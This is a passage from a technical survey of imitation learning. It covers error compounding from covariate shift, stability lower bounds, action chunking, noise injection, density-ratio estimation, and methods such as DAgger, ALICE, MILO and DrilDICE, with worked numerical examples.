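A system is open-loop stable if this holds for actions fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if this holds when the actions come from the policy and $u_k$ is a perturbation added to each one. The doubling system is closed-loop stable under the expert but not open-loop stable.

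If the system is closed-loop stable under the *learner*, errors cannot grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, if the reward also changes gradually, $L$ is at most $\kappa(2+\ell)/(1-\rho)$, where $\ell$ limits how fast the learner's action changes with the state. With $\kappa = 2$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\ell = 1$, this bound is 60 for an episode of any length.

One way to get this property is to require it during training. In *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021) assume that the designer knows the dynamics, and they restrict the learner to policies that meet a stability condition the expert also meets. For systems in which nearby runs converge exponentially, the learner needs on the order of $q/\alpha^2$ demonstrations regardless of the horizon, where $q$ is the effective number of parameters and $\alpha$ is the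 total action error tolerated along the learner's own path.

The guarantee weakens gradually as convergence slows. Tu and colleagues analyze a family of systems in which the pull toward 0 weakens near 0. For one such system, the sufficient number grows as $qH^3/\alpha^4$, so doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies it by eight. It still grows much more slowly than the general bound without stability, which is exponential in $H$.

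### Two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart

A learner that doesn't know the dynamics cannot check whether it keeps the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this limitation matters a great deal even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert.

Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the action has two components, $u$ and $v$. For one value of the construction's parameter, the systems are:

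| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $1.25x + 0.375y + u$ | $-0.9375x + 0.375y + u$ |
| Next $y$ | $-0.375x + 0.5y + v$ | $0.5y + v$ |
| Expert's $u$ | $-1.25x - 0.375y$ | $0.9375x - 0.375y$ |
| Expert's $v$ | $0.375x$ | $0$ |

Both systems are open-loop stable. Under its own expert, each sends $x$ to 0 and halves $y$ at every step. If the recordings start with $x = 0$, then $x$ stays at 0 and the recorded actions are $u = -0.375y$ and $v = 0$ for both systems. A learner therefore cannot tell which system produced the recordings, however many it has.

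Suppose a learner copies $u = -0.375y$ and must choose a response $ax$ to deviations in $x$, which it has never seen. The next $x$ is $(1.25 + a)x$ in system 1 and $(-0.9375 + a)x$ in system 2. Deviations shrink in system 1 only if $a$ is between $-2.25$ and $-0.25$, and in system 2 only if $a$ is between $-0.0625$ and $1.9375$, and these ranges do not overlap. With the best compromise, $a \approx -0.156$, the deviation grows by about 9% per step in both systems.

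Setting $a = 0$ fails in system 1 even though that system is stable when left alone, because $y$ pulls $x$ back. The expert's recorded action cancels that pull, but the expert remains stable because it also corrects $x$ directly. The learner copies the cancellation without the correction. Playing $u = v = 0$ would be stable in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert.

The construction also needs something to push $x$ away from 0. A few exact demonstrations would let the learner copy an expert this simple perfectly on the states it starts from, so in the full construction half of the episodes start in a different region. There, the expert's action is a curved function of the state that no finite set of examples determines exactly, and the system sets the next $x$ to the gap between the expert's action and the action taken. The expert therefore lands on 0, while the learner misses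 0 by its error, in the direction that no demonstration covers.

With $n$ demonstrations, a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to order $n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to the curved function and $s$ measures its smoothness. But for any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, some system in the family gives an expected regret of at least

$$c\,\min\left(1.05^H\, n^{-s/k},\ \text{ceiling}\right).$$

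The ceiling depends on how abruptly the policy may change from state to state. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. Offsetting the growth from 142 extra steps requires an error a thousand times smaller, which takes a million times as many demonstrations if $s/k = 1/2$. The probability of large errors also does not shrink with more data, so a few rare episodes do not explain the result.

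The constant $c$ has no stated numerical value, and the theorem concerns the worst system in a constructed family. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that avoids exponential error growth, but it doesn't predict how far a particular robot will drift.

### Which policies the lower bound covers

The theorem restricts the policy but not the training method. It applies to behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning and methods that first infer a reward function, as long as they do not interact further with the system. It holds even if the learner knows the true costs.

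| Policy | Does the $1.05^H$ bound apply? |
|---|---|
| Smooth, deterministic, uses only the current state | Yes |
| The same, plus noise with the same distribution in every state | Yes |
| Smooth on average, with randomness that depends on the state | Only a weaker version |
| Jumps between very different actions in nearby states | No |
| Uses a clock or memory, or commits to several actions at once | No |

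The weaker version covers most policies that mix several distributions. In this version, the error grows as $1.05^H$ only up to a limit. That limit falls with more data, but more slowly than the error on the expert's states. The weaker version also uses a measure of cost that gives extra weight to rare large errors.

A variant of the doubling system shows why the exceptions avoid exponential error growth. Let $x' = 2x + u$ or $x' = -2x + u$, with the sign unknown. A smooth policy has a single slope near 0, and no slope keeps small deviations from growing under both signs. A policy that depends on the time step can set $u = -2x$ at odd steps and $u = 2x$ at even steps. One of these choices sends $x$ to 0, and the other multiplies its size by 4 at most once before that, so an initial deviation of 0.001 never exceeds 0.004.

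A policy can use randomness instead of a clock. If it picks $2x$ or $-2x$ by a coin toss, it removes the deviation with probability 1/2 at each step and quadruples it otherwise. After five steps, only one episode in 32 still has a deviation, but there it has grown from 0.001 to about 1. If the deviation is capped at 1, its average peaks at about 0.03 and then halves at every step. Without a clock or randomness, a policy can still switch between $2x$ and $-2x$ according to the size of $x$, but it then has infinitely many jumps near $x = 0$.

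Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such tricks avoid exponential error growth in their construction. They do not prove that robotics policies, which are not designed around an unknown sign, avoid it in general.

Their simulations are consistent with this. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations of a four-dimensional version of the construction. During training, the plain cloned policy's error on held-out data fell while its error when controlling the system rose. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and they improved further when they executed four or eight actions at a time. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damps their effects.

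**If the system is not open-loop stable, no choice of policy avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.** A separate theorem shows that for every algorithm, including those whose policies use randomness and memory, some system that is closed-loop stable under the expert but not open-loop stable gives an expected regret of at least a constant times $\min(2^H n^{-s/k}, 1)$.

In this construction, the system enlarges any deviation and turns it in a new, unknown direction at every step. The expert never deviates, so its recordings contain no information about these directions. With many dimensions, almost any correction the learner guesses is nearly at right angles to the deviation and hardly reduces it. The theorem therefore requires $H \le \frac{1}{2}e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, which means at least 43 dimensions for 100 steps. In one dimension there are only two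 possible directions, which is why alternating works there.

### Expert states that are spread out

In all these constructions, the recordings cover only a few states or directions. If the expert's states are spread out, a change of measure becomes possible again, though only over short distances.

Simchowitz and colleagues call a distribution of states well-spread if it has a density $p$ and there is a closed, bounded, convex region with two properties. Inside the region, $\log p$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. And a state falls outside the region, or within a distance $\sigma_0$ of its edge, with probability at most $\eta$. Now shift a state $x$ by $\sigma w$, where $\sigma \le \sigma_0$ and $w$ is an independent random vector of length at most 1. For any function $f$ with values between 0 and $B$,

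$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\sigma w)\right] \le e^{\lambda\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\right] + \eta B.$$

Inside the region, a shift of length at most $\sigma$ changes the density by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda\sigma}$, so this factor acts as a density ratio. The term $\eta B$ covers the contribution from outside the region, just as the split bound has a separate term for states outside $G$.

The car that drives one millimeter to the left of the expert's line had an infinite density ratio because the expert never left that line. If the expert's sideways position varies, and its log density $\log p$ changes by at most 10 per meter, a shift of one millimeter changes the density by a factor of at most $e^{0.01} \approx 1.01$. A shift of one meter can change it by a factor of up to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$.

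The lemma covers random shifts, but a learner's deviation depends on its own errors, so two more steps are needed. First, if both policies are smooth, a small average error over random shifts implies a small error at the worst shift of that size, up to a factor that grows with the dimension. Second, if the action error is at most $r(1-\rho)/\kappa$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of the expert's path, closed-loop stability under the expert keeps the learner within $r$ for the whole episode. With $\kappa = 2$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 0.01$, the action error can be at most 0.0005.

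For deterministic, smooth and bounded policies, and a sufficiently small $E$, the result is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \text{constant}\times\frac{H\kappa^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\left(E+\sqrt{\eta}\right).$$

In this bound, $E$ uses the root-mean-square action error at each step. The regret grows linearly with $H$, and the system need not be open-loop stable. But the bound can easily be vacuous. With $\kappa = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the fraction is $400H$. The constant is larger than 1, but even if it were 1, the bound would exceed the largest possible loss unless $E + \sqrt\eta$ were below 1/400.

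The need for a well-spread distribution can also conflict with having a good expert. An expert that halves every deviation also narrows the distribution of states, so $\lambda$ doubles at each step. If $\lambda$ starts at 10, it is above 10,000 after ten steps. The theorem requires $E$ to be at most $1/\lambda$, so $E$ must then be less than 0.0001. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that, if the expert's policy doesn't change over time, only the states pooled across all steps need to be well-spread. The alternative is to keep disturbing the expert during the recordings.

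### Executing several actions before looking again

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two robotics practices that avoid the lower bounds. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before observing the state again.

In an open-loop stable system, any deviation shrinks between decisions, even though the robot can't react during that time. Suppose that each new decision can magnify a deviation by a factor of 5, and that the system shrinks it by 10% per step between decisions. After 16 steps the shrinkage outweighs the magnification, because $5 \times 0.9^{16} \approx 0.93$.

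Zhang and colleagues prove that for long enough chunks, the squared deviation from the expert's path, capped at each step and summed over the episode, is at most a constant times the squared action error on the expert's states. The constant does not depend on $H$, and the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. The theorem assumes that the system is open-loop stable and that each chunk contains the actions some policy would take in a model of the system that the policy keeps stable. The model need not be accurate.

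In a test on the lower-bound construction, policies trained with chunks of 1 to 16 actions on 100 demonstrations of 64 steps all had a training error of at most $10^{-6}$. Deviations still grew exponentially when feedback was frequent, but longer chunks curbed the growth.

Another experiment used a simulated robot task, hanging a tool, with 50 or 100 demonstrations and 150 evaluation runs per setting. The learner saw the full state and the expert was deterministic, so two common explanations for the benefit of chunking, hidden information and experts who switch between strategies, do not apply. Executing more of the predicted actions raised the success rate far more than predicting further ahead did. The benefit faded for long chunks. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 actions leaves the robot without feedback for 1.6 seconds.

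In this task the policy commanded positions and a fast low-level controller tracked them, so the system the policy controlled was open-loop stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking ruined performance there.

### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

For systems that are not open-loop stable, the demonstrations have to be collected differently. In half of the demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the system executes them, but record the actions the expert intended.

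In the doubling system, noise of $\pm 0.1$ moves the expert to $x = \pm 0.1$, where its intended action is $\mp 0.2$. In those states, the constant learner's action is off by about 0.2, while the correcting learner's is still off by 0.001. The two learners are now easy to distinguish with a held-out test, which was not possible without the noise.

The undisturbed half of the recordings also matters. If the noise always has size 0.1, the noisy recordings never return to $x = 0$. A policy such as $u = -2x + \frac{1}{2}(0.01 - x^2)$ matches the expert at $\pm 0.1$ but is off by 0.005 at 0, where the expert stays when there is no noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an error is unavoidable with noisy recordings alone, and that it grows with the square of the noise level.

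With the mixture, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times $H/\sigma^2$ times the squared action error on the recordings, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The expert has to keep the system stable, and the dynamics and policies have to be smooth, which also limits how large $\sigma$ can be. The noise does not have to spread the states in every direction. The learner's errors and the noise both enter the system through the actions, so the directions in which errors grow fastest are also the ones the noise explores most. The constants are again unspecified, so the theorem shows that the bound grows linearly in $H$ but does not give a numerical bound for a particular learner.

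Recording the noisy action instead would give the expert's actions a density, so $D_H^2$ could fall below 2 for a learner that adds similar noise. But a guarantee based on $D_H^2$ would then apply only to policies that keep adding noise when deployed. In HalfCheetah, where each action has six components between $-1$ and 1, noise of size 1 amounts to about 0.4 per component. Training on the noisy actions also failed badly in practice, while training on the intended actions improved performance.

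Zhang and colleagues compared their noise-injection method with DAgger and with DART, which adjusts its noise to the learner's errors. Episodes lasted 300 steps. DAgger and DART collected data in five rounds, updating the learner each time, while noise injection collected all its data in advance and performed about as well on HalfCheetah. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection improved performance reliably, whereas the iterative methods sometimes fell short. The noise had to be smaller for the humanoid because too much makes it fall during the demonstrations.

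## Measuring and extending what the demonstrations cover

A density-ratio bound needs a finite $C$, but we cannot establish that $C$ is finite from recordings of the expert. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step 50 in one episode out of a million. In 99.9% of datasets of 1,000 demonstrations, that state never appears at step 50, just as it wouldn't if the expert never went there. If the learner is in that state at step 50 in 5% of its episodes, the ratio there is 50,000, whereas it would be infinite if the expert never went there.

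Running the learner can show that the ratio of its state probabilities to the expert's is large. If a state never appears in 1,000 demonstrations, the expert's probability of visiting it is at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the learner visits that state 5% of the time, the ratio is at least $0.05/0.003 \approx 17$. An upper limit on the ratio requires knowledge of the task, such as a minimum rate at which wind pushes every driver off the road, because samples alone can't provide one.

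Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey the same difficulty in fields from chemistry to climate science. If the process of interest can do something that the recorded process cannot, the data determine at best a range for the average we want. The width of that range depends on extra assumptions, such as that outcomes change gradually from state to state. In road version A, 90.5% of the learner's episodes never leave the road, and the expert could have produced any of them. The density ratio fails to exist because of the other 9.5%. Chen and colleagues' claim that a single unreachable transition makes the two distributions over episodes mutually singular is therefore too strong, since it would mean that no episode can come from both.

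Even when a ratio exists, estimating it from whole episodes works poorly. The survey shows that if the one-step ratios are independent, their average squares multiply across steps. If the average square is 1.05 per step, it grows to $1.05^{100} \approx 130$ over 100 steps, so 1,000 reweighted episodes are about as informative as 8 ordinary ones. Ratios between state distributions avoid this multiplication.

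### Counting departures from the demonstrated states

The easiest quantity to measure is how often the learner leaves a chosen set $G$ of well-covered states, which appears in the extra term of the split bound. If the learner stays inside $G$ in all of 300 episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of leaving in an episode is about 1%. With $H = 100$ and $\mu = 1$, departures then add at most 1 to the regret bound.

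With camera images, someone has to decide which states count as outside the demonstrations' coverage. One option is to measure the distance from each new state to the nearest demonstrated state and set the cutoff so that 99% of the states in held-out demonstrations fall inside. The features used for the distance matter because a coarser description of the state can only lower the density ratio. A learner can therefore look well covered in a two-dimensional plot and still differ from the expert in something the plot leaves out.

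### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

The split bound also needs $C_G$, the largest density ratio inside $G$. A common way to estimate density ratios is to train a classifier. Take equal numbers of states from the learner's runs and from the demonstrations, and train the classifier to predict which source each state came from. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, describe the standard version, which uses the logistic loss. With unlimited data, the best prediction for the probability that state $s$ came from the learner is

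$$h(s) = \frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_{\hat\pi}(s)+d_{\pi^*}(s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)} = \frac{h(s)}{1-h(s)}.$$

On the windy road, the expert is off the road on 0.1% of its steps and the first learner on 0.2%. The classifier should therefore assign an off-road state a 2/3 probability of coming from the learner, and the formula then gives the correct ratio of 2.

On the windless road, the formula returns a meaningless number. Suppose 48 of 1,000 states from the version A learner are off the road and none of the expert's are. Statisticians often add a small constant to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Adding 1 gives a ratio of 49 and adding 0.01 gives 4,801, but the true ratio is infinite. In a neural network, regularization and the point at which training stops have the same effect as the constant.

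The classifier can also overestimate how much two distributions differ. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two normal distributions with variance 1, centered at $m$ and $-m$. The true log ratio is $2mx$, which has a finite slope. But if the two samples don't overlap, logistic regression can always improve its fit by making the slope steeper, so the estimated slope goes to infinity.

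A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while its ratios are badly wrong. If it estimates a ratio of 1,000 at one of the learner's states, it assigns that state to the learner with 99.9% probability. Raising the estimate to a million lowers the loss on that state by only 0.001, so the two values are hard to tell apart from the data. Rhodes and colleagues demonstrate this with two normal distributions centered at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. Their estimate is far off even with 10,000 samples and a one-parameter classifier that can represent the true ratio exactly. Increasing the number of samples exponentially reduces the error only linearly.

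Rhodes and colleagues find that classification usually works if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio, is below about 20, but it fails in their own example, where the divergence is only about 13. To fix this, they build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two samples, estimate the ratio between each neighboring pair, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier in the chain trains on its own pair of datasets but must then make predictions for states from outside that pair. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but report that it caused no trouble in their experiments. The method also assumes that the denominator is positive wherever the numerator is, so it cannot help with states the expert never visits.

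Two checks can expose an unreliable estimate. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends comparing histograms of the estimated log ratios in the two samples, because a lack of overlap indicates little shared support. In imitation learning, a more likely warning sign is a small group of the learner's states with higher ratios than any demonstrated state. In version A, this group would make up 4.8% of the learner's sample.

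The other check averages the ratio over the expert's states. If the estimates are accurate, this average equals the share of the learner's time spent inside the expert's support. It is 1 on the windy road and 0.952 in version A. But an average below 1 can also mean that the demonstrations missed some rare expert states, so this check does not distinguish rare states from unreachable ones either.

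### Asking the expert in the learner's states

If the expert can answer questions, no ratio is necessary. DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects the expert's actions in the states the learner reaches:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of them.
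4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation, which may not be the last one. The expert can also take some actions during early runs, so that a poor first policy doesn't waste time in irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues found that the simple version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best.

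Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds combined. If each round has unlimited runs and the number of rounds grows nearly in proportion to $\mu H$, some policy in the sequence has regret of at most $\mu H\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. This is the $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$ bound with an error rate that training can control. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ can be higher than the error rate on the expert's states, because one policy has to be right in a wider range of situations.

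With a fixed number of runs per round, the theorem requires on the order of $\mu^2H^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds to hold with probability $1-\delta$. Ignoring constants, that is about 30,000 rounds for $H = 100$, $\mu = 1$ and 95% confidence, or 3 million expert answers at one run per round. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce this to about 300 rounds. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks do not have.

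Easy problems take much less data. In road version A, 30 runs of the learner have a 95% chance of including at least one departure from the road. When the learner leaves the road, the expert's answer is to steer back. A learner that learns this becomes the version B learner, with a regret of 0.1 instead of 4.89. In version C, which has the ravine, the expert's answers come too late to help.

Someone also has to let an imperfect policy drive. Spencer and colleagues point out that a human expert has to name the right action quickly without seeing its effect, which is hard for steering or arm movements.

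### Reweighting and moment matching in a simulator

Spencer and colleagues designed ALICE for engineers who have recordings and an accurate simulator but no expert to ask. The simulator shows which states the learner reaches, and ALICE adjusts the training loss to account for them.

One version weights each demonstrated state by its estimated density ratio. On the windy road, the learner that errs only off the road, where it never steers back, has a regret of 4.79. One that errs on 0.1% of its steps on the road but always steers back has a regret of about 0.1. Both have an error rate of about 0.1% on the expert's states, so ordinary training doesn't favor either. For the first learner, a weight of 48 on the off-road states raises the training error to 4.8%, so weighted training favors the second.

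Once the learner changes, so do the states it visits, and the off-road weight falls from 48 to about 2. ALICE therefore alternates between running the learner and retraining it, or trains a separate policy for each step in order. If $\varepsilon_w$ is the reweighted error rate and $\gamma$ is the average error in the estimated ratios, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H(\varepsilon_w + \gamma).$$

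Here $\gamma$ has to be an average of absolute errors. The paper's theorem omits the absolute value, which would let overestimates cancel underestimates. Giving every state a weight of 1, as plain behavior cloning does, would then count as a perfect estimate, because the true ratios also average 1 over the expert's states. The theorem would guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 for the learner whose regret is 4.79. With absolute values, $\gamma$ is about 0.094 for that learner and the bound is 9.5.

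Spencer and colleagues often raise the estimated ratios to a power between 0 and 1 to limit extreme values. A power of 0.5 would reduce the weight of 48 to about 7. Reweighting changes where a limited policy makes its errors, but it adds no information. The demonstrations on the windless road include no off-road examples to reweight.

Moment matching can work in states the demonstrations don't cover. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* introduces this loss. The learner looks for an action that makes its next state resemble the expert's states at that step, instead of copying the expert's action. An adversary chooses, from a given family of functions of the state, the one whose average differs most between learner and expert, and training reduces that difference. If a car is off the road, the learner can discover in the simulator that steering back puts the car where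 the expert would be, even though no demonstration shows this.

The method requires that the learner can return to the expert's states in a single step from anywhere, but it does not require a finite density ratio. A car that needs three steps to return fails this condition, as does a car in the ravine. The regret bound is $2H(\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_b)$, where $\varepsilon_m$ is the remaining mismatch and $\varepsilon_b$ measures how well the family of functions can represent the expert's values. Spencer and colleagues also combine the two losses by matching next states from reweighted demonstrations, which again requires a finite ratio.

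The experiments could not demonstrate an improvement because plain behavior cloning left almost no room for one. It was trained on 25 expert episodes in each of seven common benchmarks, and the results were averaged over seven random seeds. In five benchmarks, its average score was within the expert's own margin of variation or above the expert's average. On the other two, the simulated walking and hopping robots Walker2d and Hopper, it reached 97% and 92% of the expert's score. The largest gap was on the four-legged Ant, where it reached 80%, but this was within the expert's margin because the expert's scores also varied widely.

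Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks fall in their easy regime, where the error rate can be zero, and that earlier reports of failure came from weak optimization or restrictive policy classes. A score near the expert's shows only that any errors did little harm, so the error rate may still be above zero. Either way, success on these benchmarks is little evidence of how a method handles states the expert never visits.

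### Using data from less skilled policies

Sometimes there is no expert to ask and no simulator, but there is a large log of someone else operating the same system, perhaps badly. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) presents MILO, a method that uses such a log to learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then trains the policy inside that model. The policy's loss combines a measure of how easily an adversary can tell the policy's states and actions from the expert's with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. In the paper's experiments, the penalty is the largest disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same log.

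The log has to cover the expert, meaning that the expert's frequency for each state-action pair, divided by the log's, must have a finite maximum. It doesn't have to cover everything the learner might do. A policy that visits poorly covered state-action pairs incurs the penalty, while the expert's policy incurs little, so training has a good alternative to move toward.

For a finite class of $F$ possible cost functions and $n$ recorded expert decisions, the regret is at most

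$$8H^2\,\bar\sigma + 2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2F/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $\bar\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, capped at 1 and averaged over the expert's states and actions. The second term grows only linearly with the horizon. For $H = 100$, $F = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it drops below the maximum loss of 100 at 22 expert decisions and reaches 1 at about 212,000.

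The first term is more demanding, since the bound is informative only when $\bar\sigma$ is below 0.00125. Chang and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in problems with finitely many states. Under that formula, reaching this threshold in the road example, which has two states and two actions, takes about 2 million logged examples of the expert's action on the road. The theorem shows which kind of coverage is sufficient, but it would rarely certify a particular policy.

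Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots, each with a log of a million steps from a policy that scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's score. With very few expert decisions (100 for the humanoid), MILO came close to the expert on three robots and beat behavior cloning on all five. These comparisons test learning from scarce data more than coping with unreachable states. Chang and colleagues note that behavior cloning succeeds on these tasks with a single complete demonstration, so they sampled isolated decisions to make the problem harder.

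They also replaced the logs with ones from weaker policies, which they assumed cover less of what the expert does. The table gives each score as a fraction of the expert's score.

| Policy that produced the log | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| About half the original score | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
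| Random actions | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Performance falls as coverage falls, but the point at which it drops varies widely between tasks. Logs from policies that scored about half as much as the original made HalfCheetah fail completely but hardly affected Ant, whose score collapsed only with logs of random actions.

### Preparing for several state distributions

Recordings can also misrepresent how often the expert visits each state. If a camera in one room records more often than the others, the dataset contains correct expert actions but too many states from that room. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with DrilDICE, a method that trains the policy against the least favorable state distribution in a set of plausible ones.

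A distribution is plausible if some policy could produce it, which means the time spent in each state equals the flow into it from the starting states and from other states. Without this condition, the worst-case distribution would put all its probability on the single state where the learner does worst. A penalty also keeps the distribution close to the data. DrilDICE converts the resulting distribution into a weight for each recorded example and retrains the policy with those weights.

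Seo and colleagues explicitly exclude two kinds of shift: changes in how the system responds to actions, and noise in the expert's actions. DrilDICE also implicitly excludes states missing from the data, because it only reweights recorded examples, multiplying each by a plausible frequency divided by the frequency in the data. On the windless road, it would therefore not teach the learner to steer back.

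DrilDICE outperformed behavior cloning in a four-room grid world after one room's share of the data was raised from 8.9% to 40%. DrilDICE's average score was 95.0 out of 100, compared with 88.5 for behavior cloning. Over each method's worst quarter of episodes, DrilDICE averaged 80.2 and behavior cloning averaged 55.3.

Another test used only some of the time steps from recordings of simulated robots. DrilDICE had the highest average in 11 of the 12 settings. On HalfCheetah, DrilDICE scored 77.1 and behavior cloning scored 72.7 when the sampling favored early steps, but they scored 5.7 and 2.4 when it favored late steps. Under the late-step sampling rule, only about one sampled step in 100,000 comes from the first tenth of an episode, so the learner had almost no examples of how to start running.

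### A robot that copied its teacher's jitter

*Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot experiment that helps to separate missing states from another cause of failure. A large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements handled most of a task but failed in short phases that require precision, such as pushing a peg into a socket. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small specialist controllers for those phases, and the robot succeeded every time when a specialist took over. Fine-tuning the large policy on 10 recordings of specialist-assisted runs worked less well, but on two-arm peg insertion it still raised the number of successes from 0 to 18 out of 30 trials.

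Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop from 100% to 60%. The fine-tuned policy reached situations outside the recordings, and it also copied the specialist's jerky, partly random movements. They tested the second explanation by keeping the recorded states and changing only the actions the policy learned from:

| Actions used for training, same recorded states | Success in 30 trials | Jerkiness (m/s³) |
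|---|---|---|
| The specialist's recorded action | 60% | 11.1 |
| One new action from the specialist | 67% | 9.2 |
| Eight new actions, equal weight | 77% | 7.3 |
| Eight new actions, weighted by estimated value | 90% | 6.7 |

Better actions recovered 30 of the 40 lost percentage points without adding any states. Removing jitter may not account for all of that gain, because several actions per state also give the policy examples of alternatives that work.

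A test of coverage kept the best kind of training action and varied the states. Ten more specialist-assisted recordings left success at 90%, while ten runs of the fine-tuned policy, labeled afterwards by the specialist, raised it to 100%. On a second task, clearing bowls from a table, success was 80% with the extra recordings and 100% with the labeled policy runs.

The evidence for coverage is stronger on table clearing than on peg insertion. The split on peg insertion was three failures to none, and two equally good policies would produce a split that lopsided about 24% of the time. The split on table clearing was six failures to none, which would happen 2.4% of the time. With 50 specialist-assisted recordings and no runs of its own, the policy reached 100% success on peg insertion and 90% on table clearing, as we would expect if larger datasets gradually pick up more recoveries.

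During this stage, Jiang and colleagues kept updating the critic, a separate network that estimates the value of each proposed action. The learner's own states were not enough without these updates. When they froze the critic, success held steady at first and then declined with further training. A label in a new state helps only if it is right, and a critic that has never seen that state may rank the actions badly.

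They also compared their method with HG-DAgger, in which a human takes over when the robot goes wrong and the corrections are added to the training data. With 50 additional runs per task for each method, HG-DAgger succeeded in 74% of trials across the four longer tasks and their method in 100%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of states, because HG-DAgger's labels came from a human and their method's came from trained specialists. A perfect score in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

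### Matching the repair to the failure

| Situation | Bound that fails | Usable repair |
|---|---|---|
| States the expert does reach are missing from a small dataset | $SH^2/N$ with its constants is vacuous | More demonstrations |
| The learner reaches states the expert never visits, and the expert can answer queries and recover | $HC\mu\varepsilon$ is infinite | DAgger |
| The same, with a simulator instead of an expert, and one action is enough to return | $HC\mu\varepsilon$ is infinite | Moment matching |
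| The expert visits the learner's states, but rarely, and a simulator is available | $HC\mu\varepsilon$ is finite but loose | Reweighting with ALICE |
| A log from other policies covers what the expert does | $H^2\varepsilon$ is vacuous | A learned model with a penalty for uncertainty (MILO) |
| The recordings show correct actions but over-represent some states | Any bound that uses the held-out error as $\varepsilon$ | DrilDICE, if no important state is absent |
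| The recorded actions contain jitter | Any bound that treats the recorded action as the right one | Several new expert actions per state, weighted by value |
| Actions are continuous, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 | $H^2\varepsilon$ is vacuous, and $HC\mu\varepsilon$ usually is | Noise during the demonstrations, or longer action chunks if the system is open-loop stable |
| Nobody can recover from a mistake | $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$ and $HC\mu\varepsilon$ lose their advantage over $H^2\varepsilon$ | Fewer errors in the expert's own states |
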